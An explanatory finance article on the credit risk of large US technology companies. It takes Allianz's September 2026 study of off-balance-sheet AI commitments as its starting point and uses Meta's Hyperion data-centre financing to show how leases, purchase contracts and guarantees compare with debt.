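# Credit risk at the largest US technology companies after Allianz Trade's September 2026 study of hidden AI debt

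## What Allianz Trade found and the credit terms needed to read it

Credit risk is the risk that a borrower fails to pay what it owes, or starts to look more likely to fail. For years few people worried about it at the largest US technology companies, because most of these companies paid for their data centres out of their own earnings. Data centres for artificial intelligence, and the chips inside them, now cost more than the companies' spare cash will cover, and MUFG (2026), the Japanese bank, describes the sector as relying heavily on the debt market. Five of the biggest builders had borrowed $121 billion in 2025 by mid-November, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years, according to a Bank of America count in Fortune (2025). Goldman Sachs expects five such companies to issue about $250 billion of bonds in 2026 and $400 billion in 2027, Murugaboopathy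 (2026) reported for Reuters. The industry calls these companies hyperscalers, meaning that they run very large data centres and either use the computing power themselves or rent it out. Sources differ on which companies they include.

Besides borrowing money, the largest US technology companies have signed long leases on unfinished buildings and contracts to buy chips and power for years ahead. Under accounting rules, most of these commitments do not yet count as debt. In September 2026, four researchers at the German insurance group Allianz tried to estimate how much weaker the companies would look as borrowers if these commitments were included.

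### The study and its publishers

Allianz's *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt* lists Ludovic Subran, Alexander Hirt, Ziqi Ye and Maximilian Bong-Maurer as its authors. All four work at Allianz Investment Management, which manages the group's own investments, but the findings have become associated with Allianz Trade, the group's credit insurer. Allianz Trade published the study under a slightly different title, *The (A)Iceberg Beneath* (2026), dated 10 September. On 11 September, Allianz Trade issued the press release *KI-Boom auf Pump* in Hamburg, and its Austrian partner, Acredia, issued *KI-Ausbau lässt verdeckte Verpflichtungen großer Tech-Konzerne...* (2026) in Vienna.

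A credit insurer covers businesses against customers who do not pay. Suppose a manufacturer delivers $2 million of cooling equipment to a data-centre operator and allows it 60 days to pay. If the operator goes bust before paying, the insurer covers most of the loss. Acredia, one such insurer, has access to payment records on more than 80 million companies, according to Advantage Austria's *Acredia Versicherung AG*. Credit insurers have to care about the AI supply chain, and Allianz Trade's *The AI boom* had already identified the "neoclouds" as a danger zone there. These heavily indebted companies operate data centres built specially for AI and depend on prices staying high.

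The eight companies in the September study also matter to Allianz because insurers invest much of their premium income in bonds before they pay claims. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from researchers at the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks), lists insurers among the investors with growing ties to the hyperscalers. Allianz Trade's summary ends with advice for bond investors on how much technology debt to hold. An insurer that already owns these bonds loses when the market demands a higher return for the risk, while one with new money to invest benefits. These interests don't invalidate the study's arithmetic, but Allianz is a large buyer of bonds, so it is not neutral when it argues that they pay too little.

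The panel consists of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX. The headline findings, as Allianz and Acredia give them, are these:

- The eight companies' long-term debt rose by 86 percent in the 12 months to mid-2026.
- Their off-balance-sheet commitments (signed obligations to pay in future that do not yet count as liabilities) rose in a year from $573 billion to about $2.6 trillion.
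- Counting those commitments makes the debt burden nearly 150 percent higher on average. A company with $100 of debt would have almost $250.
- Credit quality, as three models estimate it from debt and share prices, then comes out one or two steps lower.
- Default remains remote.

Sources disagree about which companies the $2.6 trillion rise covers. Acredia gives it for all eight, whereas *Verborgen AI-schuldenberg vergroot risico voor Nederlands pensioengeld*, on the Dutch investment site Analist.nl, attributes it to five of them: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Allianz's own web page gives only "more than $1 trillion" for the eight. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley counted $1.1 trillion in data-centre leases alone. The figure on Allianz's page is close to that, so it may leave out most of the contracts for chips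 and equipment.

### What lenders stand to gain and lose

The study's central argument is that lenders can lose money if the AI build-out fails but don't earn more if it succeeds. A lender who buys $100 of a company's ten-year bonds at 6 percent can at best collect $6 a year and get the $100 back. If AI triples the company's profits, the lender still collects $6 a year, and the shareholders keep the extra profit. If AI disappoints badly enough, the lender may not recover the whole $100. Allianz adds that this imbalance has grown along with the debt, and doubts that the interest lenders earn has kept up.

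Lotfi Karoui, of the bond manager PIMCO, had reached much the same view in May. *What Would The Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending?* (Karoui, 2026) treats the AI build-out as a case of asset substitution, in which shareholders can profit by moving the company into riskier projects after lenders have fixed their terms. This is possible because shareholders keep any extra gain, while lenders bear part of any extra loss.

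This is right as far as it goes, but the short version ("equity gets the upside, credit gets the loss") leaves out that shareholders lose first. Allianz puts the panel's leverage, on recognised debt alone, between 0.2 and 6.8 percent. Picture a company near the top of that range, worth $100 billion in all and owing $7 billion. If half its value disappears, the shareholders are $50 billion poorer and the lenders' claims are still covered seven times over. The value would have to fall by more than 93 percent before the lenders' claims exceeded what was left. Add 150 percent to the debt, as the study does on average, and the figure is still above 82 percent. (A real company can run out of cash well before that point, so these numbers flatter the lender's position somewhat.)

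Every corporate bond also has this imbalance, whether or not it funds AI. The best case is fixed and the worst is open-ended, and investors accept this because the borrower pays them something for the risk. The imbalance alone therefore cannot show that lenders to these companies are getting a bad deal, which depends on how large the risk is and how much they are paid for it.

### Bonds, spreads and the 2 percent puzzle

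A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. An investor who buys a new $1,000 ten-year bond with a 5 percent coupon receives $50 a year for ten years and then gets the $1,000 back. The investor can also sell the bond before then at the market price. The yield is the yearly return a buyer would earn by paying that price and holding the bond to the end. Price and yield move in opposite directions. If buyers start to require a 6 percent yield, they won't pay $1,000 for a bond that yields only 5 percent at that price, so its price falls until it yields 6 percent.

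A credit spread is the extra yearly yield a company pays over a US Treasury bond of the same length, which investors treat as safe. If a ten-year Treasury bond yields 4.8 percent and a company's ten-year bond yields 5.8 percent, the spread is one percentage point. Traders measure spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this spread is 100 basis points. Oracle's spread widened by 48 basis points between 1 September and 14 November 2025, according to Fortune. On $1 billion of new borrowing, that adds $4.8 million a year in interest.

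Allianz wrote that creditors "are compensated with under 1% p.a." on five-year bonds and around 2 percent on ten-year ones. These figures are almost certainly spreads. Analist.nl translated both as *rendement*, the total return on the bond, which cannot be right for dollar bonds. The ten-year Treasury yielded 4.80 percent on 1 September 2026, according to CME Group's *Dec 10-Year T-Note Futures Hit Contract Lows as Yields Reach 4.8%* (2026), and no investor would accept 2 percent from Oracle when the US government was offering 4.8 percent. *Credit risk relocated, not removed*, by Subran, Ye and Hernandez Ortiz, two of whom also co-wrote the Allianz study, puts the total yield on sound dollar corporate bonds near 5.2 percent and treats the return over government bonds separately.

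Even as a spread, 2 percent looks high. Murugaboopathy found a median spread of 60 basis points on five- to seven-year bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which fits "under 1%". But the median on their bonds of more than 20 years was 118 basis points, and a ten-year bond should fall between the two. SpaceX's ten-year bond comes close to 2 percent, at 192 basis points in mid-July by MUFG's figures. "Around 2%" therefore seems to describe the riskier companies in the panel better than a typical one. If so, most lenders to these companies earn less for ten-year risk than the study's wording suggests, which would strengthen its case.

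### Insurance against default, and the rating scales

Credit default swaps (CDS) provide a second market price for the same risk. The buyer of a CDS pays a yearly fee, quoted in basis points of the sum covered, and the seller makes up the loss if a named borrower defaults. MUFG reported that five-year cover on Oracle cost 189 basis points on 17 July 2026, so protecting $10 million of Oracle's debt cost roughly $189,000 a year. The same cover on an index of sound companies cost about $51,000. Investors can buy the contract without owning an Oracle bond, and they use it to bet on the AI build-out generally or hedge their exposure to it.

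Rating agencies offer an opinion where these markets offer a price. Moody's and S&P, the two largest, grade borrowers on scales that differ mainly in spelling:

| Moody's | S&P | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Aaa | AAA | investment grade |
| Aa1, Aa2, Aa3 | AA+, AA, AA- | investment grade |
| A1, A2, A3 | A+, A, A- | investment grade |
| Baa1, Baa2, Baa3 | BBB+, BBB, BBB- | investment grade |
| Ba1 and below | BB+ and below | high yield, or "junk" |

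A notch is one step on the full rating scale, such as a move from Aa1 to Aa2. The most important boundary is just below Baa3 and BBB-, because many funds are allowed to hold few or no bonds rated below it. S&P unexpectedly cut Oracle to BBB- on 9 July 2026, and one more notch down would make it junk on S&P's scale.

The study uses "notch" loosely, evidently to mean a whole letter grade (one row of the table above). Its summary describes credit quality falling by "1-2 notches" and gives as examples Microsoft, which goes from Aaa to A, and Meta, which goes from Baa to Ba. On Moody's full scale, the distance from Aaa to A is at least four notches (Aa1, Aa2, Aa3, A1) and may be six. A reader who takes "1-2 notches" in the rating agencies' sense will picture something like a fall from Aaa to Aa2 and badly underestimate the result.

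These are also model-implied ratings. A model estimates the chance of default, and the researchers look up the grade that usually goes with it. Moody's itself has not rated Meta Ba, and Allianz acknowledges that its models rate Meta below the agencies' grade even before counting the commitments.

### Losing money without a default

Even if default is remote, a downgrade matters to anyone who might need to sell their bonds. In Acredia's release, chief executive Michael Kolb says the main danger for investors is continued repricing, in which wider spreads reduce the bonds' market value even though the companies keep making their payments.

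SpaceX's first bond sale is an example. It raised $25 billion in a deal priced on 23 June 2026, with the ten-year bonds at a spread of 140 basis points. By 17 July, that spread had widened to 192 basis points, according to MUFG. If Treasury yields don't change, an extra 52 basis points lowers the price of a ten-year bond yielding around 6 percent by a little under 4 percent, so a $1,000 investment would have fallen to about $962. SpaceX had not missed a payment, but the loss equalled nearly three years of the premium the investor was earning for the risk.

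An investor who holds the bond for all ten years, and whom SpaceX repays, gets every dollar promised. The paper loss hurts investors who sell early or must report their holdings at market value. How much widening they can absorb depends on what they measure their returns against. Subran and colleagues estimate that the full 5.2 percent yield on investment-grade dollar bonds can largely offset a widening of 30 to 50 basis points, but the part earned over government bonds covers only about 10. The second figure can be checked against the average spread in July, which was 76 basis points, or 0.76 percent a year. A bond whose price falls 7 percent for each percentage point of extra yield loses 0.7 percent when its spread widens by 10 basis points, which is nearly all of what that spread earns in a year.

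Moves of that size have been common in 2026. Of 91 hyperscaler bonds issued this year, Murugaboopathy found 78 trading at higher yields on 28 July than at issue, with a median rise of about 22 basis points. The comparison uses whole yields, so some of that rise will reflect Treasury yields rather than doubt about the companies. MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026) offers better evidence that investors' view of the borrowers has changed. The index and analytics firm agrees with Allianz that default at the hyperscalers is extremely remote, and it singles out Oracle as the one whose spreads were already high. But it also found that by late July spreads at every hyperscaler except Apple had begun to widen when share prices fell and narrow when they rose, a pattern that is common in junk bonds but rare in bonds from the safest borrowers.

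## Counting the commitments that are not on the balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a single day. US companies publish one every quarter, in a 10-Q report or, once a year, a 10-K, followed by many pages of notes. The commitments that Allianz counted are in those notes, which describe leases, purchase contracts, guarantees (a small part of the total), and stakes in ventures that do their own borrowing.

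### Why a signed contract is not yet a liability

Under ASC 842, the US accounting standard for leases, a tenant records a liability when the landlord makes the asset available for use, not when the tenant signs the lease. If a company signs a lease today for a data centre that opens in 2029, the rent stays off its balance sheet until then. From 2029, the balance sheet shows the present value of the remaining rent, which is the total minus interest for the time until each payment is due.

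Companies disclose their lease commitments in the lease note of the 10-K. A table shows the rent due each year on leases already running, and a sentence near it gives the total for leases that have "not yet commenced". In Meta's annual report for 2025, the rent in the table came to $35 billion ($26 billion at present value), and the total for leases not yet commenced was $103.77 billion. The table therefore left out three-quarters of the rent Meta had agreed to pay.

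Other companies' notes show the same imbalance. Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026) covers Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle. At the end of 2025, these five owed $307 billion in future rent on leases already under way and $662 billion on leases yet to start, up from $71 billion three years earlier.

Some rent stays off the balance sheet even after the building opens. The recorded liability covers the fixed term of the lease, plus any renewal the tenant is "reasonably certain" to take up, which Moody's interprets as a probability above 70 percent. Data-centre leases in the US used to run for 10 to 15 years, so leaving out the other renewals mattered little. Leases for AI data centres are often shorter, with options to renew, because the computing equipment wears out or becomes obsolete in four to six years. A tenant who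 renews will usually have to buy new equipment, so few companies can call a renewal reasonably certain several years ahead.

Purchase commitments stay off the balance sheet because the supplier has not yet delivered. A company that orders $1 billion of chips for next year records what it owes as the chips arrive. The same goes for take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for an agreed minimum of electricity or computing capacity even if it uses less. The note on commitments and contingencies usually gives a single figure for all such contracts, with a sentence or two on what they are for. *How to Read an AI Headline*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), cites figures from such notes of $707 billion for supply, energy and content contracts at Alphabet and $279 billion for supply and capacity contracts at Nvidia, both around mid-2026.

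Guarantees are promises to pay if someone else fails to, or if an asset loses value. A company normally records a new guarantee at its fair value, which depends on how likely a payout is. A 5 percent chance of paying $10 billion is worth very roughly $500 million, so the balance sheet would show about that much and the notes would give the full $10 billion. Broadcom, the chip designer, has made a guarantee of this general type, promising an investor up to $29 billion if a customer fails to make its lease payments. According to Broadcom's filing, as quoted by Hudson Labs, the company's exposure grows as the customer's AI equipment goes into service and shrinks as the customer pays.

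US rules treat a residual value guarantee inside a lease differently. The tenant promises to cover the owner's loss if the building is worth less than an agreed sum when the tenant leaves. The tenant records an expected payout only once it becomes probable, rather than recording the guarantee at fair value.

A company that controls a venture has to consolidate it, which means adding all the venture's debts to its own. Control depends mainly on who makes the decisions that most affect the venture's results. A technology company can own part of a venture and rent everything it builds without controlling it. The company's balance sheet then shows the value of its stake but none of the venture's borrowing. Readers can find such ventures by searching the notes for "variable interest entity", the accounting term for a business that someone may control through contracts rather than votes.

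### Meta's commitments, line by line

Meta is a good company to practise on because it puts the main items together in one note. The March column below comes from that note, *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), in its first-quarter report. The September column comes from its latest 10-Q, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元 主要投向AI算力与基础设施* (2026).

| Meta's commitments, $ billion | 31 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
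|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | 182.9 | 355.7 |
| Contracts it cannot cancel | 237.7 | 454.5 |
| Cloud capacity it may have to buy | up to 14.7 | up to 14.7 |
| Total | 435.3 | 824.9 |

The leases are for data centres and energy infrastructure and start at various dates up to 2036. The contracts cover cloud capacity that Meta buys from other companies, energy for its data centres, and hardware for Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and glasses. So part of the total has little to do with AI, though Meta does not disclose how much. Under the last item, Meta must buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, but it owes less if the provider finds other customers.

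Of the $237.7 billion in contracts at the end of March, Meta expected to pay $42.25 billion during the rest of 2026 and $47.65 billion in 2027, together about 38% of the total. The note gives no such timetable for the leases.

The $825 billion also excludes Meta's agreements to buy renewable energy for up to 25 years. These set no minimum volume, so the cost depends on use and the note gives no figure for it. The total also omits rent for optional renewal periods and Meta's guarantee of up to about $28 billion on the Hyperion data centre. Meta describes that guarantee separately.

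Any count is soon out of date because the commitments are growing so fast. Meta's leases and contracts together stood at $421 billion in March, $628 billion in June, according to BTW Media, and $810 billion in September. That is an increase of about $65 billion a month, so an analyst using the June report in September could have undercounted by about $180 billion.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

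Meta is developing Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80 percent of a joint venture with Meta, and that the project sold bonds with an A+ rating and a yield of 6.58 percent. The borrower was on the investors' side of the deal, so the bonds do not appear among Meta's debts.

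Meta will be the tenant. Its filings, which Moody's quotes, describe four-year leases that begin in 2029, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. The rent for the first four years is $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. If Meta stayed for the full 20 years at that rate, it would pay roughly $62 billion, but it has committed only to the first four.

That would leave the bondholders badly exposed, since $12.31 billion of rent isn't enough to repay $27 billion of bonds. The residual value guarantee covers the shortfall. For the first 16 years of operation, it sets a minimum value for the campus, which starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than the minimum, Meta pays the difference, provided certain other conditions are met.

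Suppose Meta leaves after four years, when the guaranteed minimum has fallen to $25 billion (an invented figure). If the campus is then worth $15 billion, Meta owes $10 billion on top of the rent it has already paid. It owes nothing more if the campus is worth at least $25 billion. How much Meta owes therefore depends on what a huge building designed for AI would sell for after its main user had chosen to leave. The market for such buildings would probably be poor then.

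Lawyers design these leases with the bonds in mind. In the deals Clifford Chance (2026) has seen, the bonds' rating follows the tenant's when a highly rated hyperscaler signs a lease lasting until the bonds mature and backs the rent with a guarantee of this kind. Hyperion's bonds are rated A+, one notch below Moody's Aa3 rating for Meta. The project's fixed lease term is short, so the lenders rely heavily on the guarantee.

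None of this is yet a liability for Meta, and much of it may never become one, even though Meta will very likely pay something. If Meta sees a 60 percent chance of renewing in 2029, renewal is not "reasonably certain", so the later rent stays off the balance sheet. The chance of leaving is then only 40 percent, so a payout under the guarantee is not "probable" and also stays off. Yet Meta will either renew and pay more rent or leave and risk a bill for the shortfall. Moody's identified this gap in February and said it may add its own adjustment to Meta's debt to account for it.

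Meta followed the rules. It stated in its 2025 annual report that a payout was not probable and that it had therefore recorded no liability. It applies much the same test to lawsuits, where it can lead to a recorded liability. After a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty in October, Meta set aside an undisclosed amount for the case (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*).

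Meta's initial rent and its guarantee for the Hyperion campus add up to about $40 billion. Cape Fear Advisors notes that Meta's own figure for its maximum exposure also adds the two, because Meta could owe both. The total assumes that the campus becomes worthless while the guaranteed minimum is still at its starting level, so it is reasonable as a worst case but too high as an estimate of what Meta will pay.

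### Why the totals differ

Several organisations have counted these commitments for the whole group, as the table above does for Meta. *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026) published a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in July. *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元* (杨), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports Moody's September count. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers the Federal Reserve's figure, and the European Central Bank (ECB) released its own count the next day.

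| Who counted | Published | Companies | Items counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei | July 2026 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Leases on data centres not yet operating; chips and servers ordered but not delivered | $1.65 trillion |
| Allianz | September 2026 | Eight or five, depending on the source | Off-balance-sheet commitments, mostly for AI | $2.6 trillion |
| Moody's | September 2026 | The same five as Nikkei | Leases, purchase commitments, guarantees | $2.8 trillion |
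| Federal Reserve | November 2026 | Those five plus Broadcom and Nvidia | Leases not yet started, take-or-pay contracts, residual value guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
| ECB | November 2026 | The Fed's seven plus Anthropic | "Total off-balance-sheet commitments" | Over $4 trillion |

Nikkei and Moody's looked at the same five companies two months apart, and the Moody's total is 70 percent higher. Timing explains part of the difference, because Nikkei published before four of the five companies had reported their June figures. Its figure for Meta, about $420 billion, almost exactly matches the leases and contracts in Meta's March report, and Meta alone added $208 billion in the June quarter. Moody's also included $137 billion of guarantees. The remaining difference of about $800 billion must come from new commitments at the other four companies or from a wider definition of a purchase commitment.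 Nikkei's count also includes some estimates.

The breakdown from Moody's shows which commitments grew:

| Five companies' commitments | 2025 | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet commenced | $662 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Purchase commitments | $528 billion | $1.57 trillion |
| Guarantees | $51 billion | $137 billion |

The lease figure in the left-hand column is the one Moody's took from filings for the end of 2025. If the other two figures have the same date, the total more than doubled in about half a year. Purchase commitments tripled and account for about two-thirds of the rise since 2025. Leases grew by more than half. Unfinished data centres attract most of the attention, and Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) had tracked their growth in March.

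The grand total is an imperfect measure of debt, because a long lease on a building is more like a loan than an order for next year's servers is. A company's total can also rise when it signs longer contracts for things it would have bought anyway, so the $1.04 trillion increase in purchase commitments does not mean that the five companies plan to spend that much more than before.

The Fed's number is the easiest to check. The Fed described its total as more than $1 trillion of leases plus more than $2 trillion of contracts and guarantees. Cape Fear Advisors went through the seven companies' filings from around the end of June and reached $3.18 trillion:

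- $1.14 trillion of leases yet to start, including $329 billion at Microsoft
- $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts
- $115 billion of guarantees, each at its maximum

This is about 4 percent above the $3.07 trillion that the newsletter read off the Fed's chart. Two separate counts from corporate notes could easily differ by that much, so the Fed's figure looks sound as a sum of what the companies disclosed.

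Guarantees are harder to count. Moody's found $137 billion at five companies, but the newsletter lists guarantees for only three of them, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, for a total of about $83 billion. The two must define guarantees differently. The amount is also changing fast. On 17 August, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion at an Ohio campus that the developer SB Energy is building, with OpenAI as a tenant. Nvidia would pay if a specified tenant became insolvent or stopped paying, and its maximum exposure declines over 20 years. That one contract nearly doubles the newsletter's $115 billion, and Nvidia signed it seven weeks after the date of the Fed's chart.

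The ECB's total is about $1 trillion higher than the Fed's for the same quarter. The two central banks used different methods, and the ECB included Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from companies already in the sample, including Amazon and Alphabet, so including it leads to double counting.

Suppose Anthropic agrees to buy $10 billion of computing from Amazon. To provide it, Amazon signs a $6 billion lease with a developer and orders $3 billion of chips from Nvidia, which orders $1 billion of parts from its suppliers. The commitments add up to $20 billion, but only $7 billion of that will go to anyone outside the three companies. Each contract is binding, so Amazon still owes the developer if Anthropic fails to pay. But Anthropic's $10 billion is income for Amazon, so a lender to Amazon should not count it as one of Amazon's obligations.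 The same objection applies, to a lesser degree, to adding up the commitments of the Fed's seven companies, since Nvidia sells chips to most of the others.

None of the totals should go directly onto a balance sheet. The Fed's sum is undiscounted, so $1 billion due in 2040 counts as much as $1 billion due next month, and the Fed warns that it is "not directly comparable" with recorded debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, called it the "potential maximum nominal value" of these obligations. He expects the seven companies' recorded debt to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026, according to Lichtenberg. It would be wrong to conclude that the companies' real debts are almost five times as large as their recorded debts.

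### Testing Allianz's $2.6 trillion

Acredia attributes Allianz's $2.6 trillion to all eight companies in the study, while the Dutch site Analist.nl attributes it to the five that Moody's counted. The Dutch version is more consistent with the other totals. Excluding guarantees, Moody's total for those five companies is about $2.66 trillion, close to Allianz's figure. A total for all eight should be higher, because it would also include Nvidia's $279 billion of supply and capacity contracts and any commitments at Apple and SpaceX.

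Allianz's $2.6 trillion could still cover eight companies if it excluded enough contracts. Alphabet's $707 billion, for example, includes contracts for content, which Allianz could reasonably have left out of a study of AI commitments. Five companies is the more likely reading, but the question remains open because Allianz's summary doesn't break the figure down by company or type of contract.

Allianz describes the "more than $1 trillion" on its web page as mostly data-centre leases and long-term agreements for computing or power. But Moody's found over $1 trillion of leases alone at five of the eight companies, so Allianz's figure seems too low to include much for the computing and power agreements.

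The study's results may be based on the smaller number, about $1.2 trillion, rather than $2.6 trillion. Allianz describes one of its tests as "recognizing leases – equivalent to 150% of debt", and it says off-balance-sheet debt raises the debt burden by roughly 150 percent on average. If recorded debt is about $800 billion, as Barr expects for his slightly different group, a 150 percent increase would add $1.2 trillion, while adding $2.6 trillion would be a 325 percent increase. Nikkei uses a broader measure of recorded debt, $1.35 trillion for five companies, but adding $2.6 trillion to that would still be an increase of more than 190 percent.

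This is only weak evidence, because an average across companies can differ substantially from a ratio of totals. But it suggests that Allianz's models included roughly $1 trillion of leases and left out most purchase contracts. If so, the fall in credit quality that Allianz reports does not come from the $2.6 trillion in the press releases, and it would be misleading to present the two as cause and effect.

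### What "hidden" gets right and wrong

The companies did not conceal these sums, although Nikkei called them "hidden debts" and Allianz compared them to the underwater part of an iceberg. Meta publishes its figures every quarter, and a newsletter could rebuild the Fed's total from public filings. Yamada himself describes the practice as legitimate under accounting rules. Moody's had written about the leases seven months before Allianz's study, so professional lenders could have known about them.

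The word "hidden" is fairer as a description of what an ordinary investor sees. A debt ratio calculated from the balance sheet alone leaves out all of these commitments, and the notes often disclose hundreds of billions of dollars in a single sentence. Yamada warns that retail investors may therefore struggle to recognise the risk.

Even a careful reader will find some information missing. Meta's notes give the maximum it could owe on Hyperion, but Meta need not publish an updated estimate of what it expects to pay while a payout is not probable. Moody's wants investors to see how that estimate changes, because a rise would be an early warning that the building was losing value. The notes also don't show how much the developers on the other side of the leases have borrowed. Barr is concerned about this wider network of lenders and borrowers, where he thinks opacity can make a sell-off worse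 because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

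## Deciding how much of a commitment is debt

A lender needs to know which of these commitments work like a loan. It can ask whether the company can cancel, what the company gets for the money, when the company must pay, and whether it would have spent the money anyway out of the cash its business brings in.

A commitment can be compared with a bond. The company received the bond money at the start, must make payments on fixed dates, can't cancel, and gets nothing new when it repays. Next March's electricity bill is very different because the company gets electricity in return, and payments from its customers should cover the cost.

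### Leases, orders and guarantees

A data-centre lease is the commitment most like a bond. The tenant usually can't leave during the fixed term, which can be long. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*, quotes an Alphabet filing with terms of one to 25 years. Without the lease, the tenant would have had to build the data centre with its own or borrowed money, so the lease serves the same purpose as a loan. But the landlord still has to deliver an unfinished building, and the tenant normally owes no rent until then.

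Headlines are an unreliable guide to whether a tenant can leave a lease. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, SpaceX's deal to supply Anthropic with computing power was a 180-day lease with a 90-day cancellation clause that either side could use. Early reports had described it as a multi-year commitment.

An order for chips is much less like debt. The buyer pays around the time of delivery and then owns the chips. It may also be able to renegotiate the order, a possibility Axios raises for these commitments in general.

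A profitable technology company can usually pay for such orders from operating cash, but these companies now spend more than they bring in. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts negative free operating cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Moody's expects capital expenditure of $800 billion in 2026 for the same group with the cloud company CoreWeave in place of SpaceX, compared with $644 billion of cash flow after dividends in the 12 months to June, according to 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026). The companies must cover the gap by borrowing, selling shares or using savings.

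Treating the orders as debt would count some of the money twice. Suppose a company orders $10 billion of chips for next year and plans to sell $4 billion of bonds to help pay for them. Its debt will rise by $4 billion, but counting the order as debt too would make the increase look like $14 billion. The order belongs in the forecast of next year's cash flow, where it helps analysts estimate how much the company will need to borrow.

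Take-or-pay contracts are harder to classify because how much of the commitment is debt depends on demand. A company that agrees to buy 500 megawatts of power for 15 years, and uses all of it, is just buying electricity. If its data centres stand half empty, it still pays for the half it doesn't use. Advisor Perspectives' *Hidden Debt*, a guest article by the portfolio manager Michael Lebowitz, makes the same point about take-or-pay contracts for AI chips.

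If a company has to pay out on a guarantee, the guarantee is more like debt than any of these other commitments, because the company can't cancel it, gets little or nothing for the money, and wouldn't otherwise have spent it. But many guarantees never cost anything. A company is more likely to have to pay out on a guarantee for an AI data centre when demand for AI falls, which is also when the company can least afford to.

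### What a lease is worth today

Suppose a lease requires $100 billion of rent, spread evenly over 15 years and paid at the end of each year. Each payment is $6.67 billion. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the first is worth $6.35 billion today, because $6.35 billion invested now would grow to $6.67 billion in a year. The last payment is worth only $3.21 billion. All 15 add up to about $69 billion, the present value of the lease. The general formula, for a yearly payment *P*, an interest rate *r* and a term of *n* years, is:

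present value = *P* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) ÷ *r*

The table shows how the answer changes with the rate and the term when the total rent stays at $100 billion.

| Interest rate | Over 15 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | $80 billion | $92 billion |
| 5 percent | $69 billion | $87 billion |
| 7 percent | $61 billion | $82 billion |

A higher rate lowers the present value. A shorter term raises it, because the tenant pays the same total sooner.

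In practice, though, total rent is usually smaller on a shorter lease of the same building. At $6.67 billion a year, five years of rent come to $33 billion, with a present value of $29 billion at 5 percent. So a tenant who signs for five years, with two five-year renewal options, might record $29 billion when the building opens, while one who signs for 15 years would record $69 billion. If the first tenant renews twice at the same rent, both will have paid the same amount.

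These are values on the day the lease starts. If the building opens in three years, the $69 billion is worth about $60 billion today. The totals in company notes include neither discount. In February, Moody's calculated that the $662 billion of leases not yet commenced at five companies equalled 113 percent of their adjusted debt, which includes leases and some other items that the agency adds. Moody's noted that the percentage would probably be lower after discounting. If all the leases resembled the 15-year example, the figure would be about 78 percent.

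### Why Hyperion could cost more than Meta will record

Meta's rent for its first four years at the Hyperion data centre comes to $12.31 billion. At a 5 percent discount rate, Meta would record a liability of about $11 billion on the opening date. If it renewed the lease for the full 20 years at the same yearly rent, the present value of the rent would be about $38 billion.

If Meta left after four years and owed $10 billion under its residual value guarantee (the same invented payout as before), that payment would be worth about $8 billion on the opening date, bringing the total to $19 billion. The recorded $11 billion would be right only if Meta left and the campus was still worth at least the guaranteed minimum.

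Moody's has said it would base any adjustment on the cash Meta is likely to pay. If the chance of staying for 20 years is 60 percent, the weighted average of $38 billion and $19 billion is about $31 billion, nearly three times the recorded figure. This may be too harsh, because Meta will renew only if it prefers that to leaving, so the later rent is partly a choice. A lender could reasonably count only what Meta can't avoid, which in this example is still $19 billion.

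### How Moody's and S&P adjust for commitments

Moody's and S&P both recalculate a company's debt before rating the company. The Moody's column below is based on its February report, and the S&P column is based on S&P Global Ratings' *Corporate Methodology* (2019) and the agency's guidance to it (2019).

| Commitment | Moody's | S&P |
|---|---|---|
| Lease already running | Adds it to debt | Adds it to debt and may raise the amount if the term looks artificially short |
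| Lease not yet commenced | Adds it when the lease starts | Generally follows the balance sheet, but counted future leases at Oracle |
| Purchase commitment | Leaves most of them out | Leaves it out, with exceptions for some take-or-pay contracts |
| Guarantee of another company's debt | Adds the fair value on the balance sheet, if material | Usually adds the guaranteed amount, or less if it expects a smaller loss |
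| Residual value guarantee in a lease | May add an estimate of the likely payment | Decides case by case |

S&P doesn't count ordinary purchase commitments as debt because the supplier still has to deliver. It also subtracts cash that a company could readily use to repay debt, so a company with large holdings of such cash has less debt by S&P's measure.

S&P normally counts a guarantee as debt unless the company receiving the support is investment grade. Under the 2019 method, it would therefore normally count Nvidia's promise of up to $105 billion at an Ohio data centre as debt, unless the tenant Nvidia supports was investment grade or S&P expected a smaller loss.

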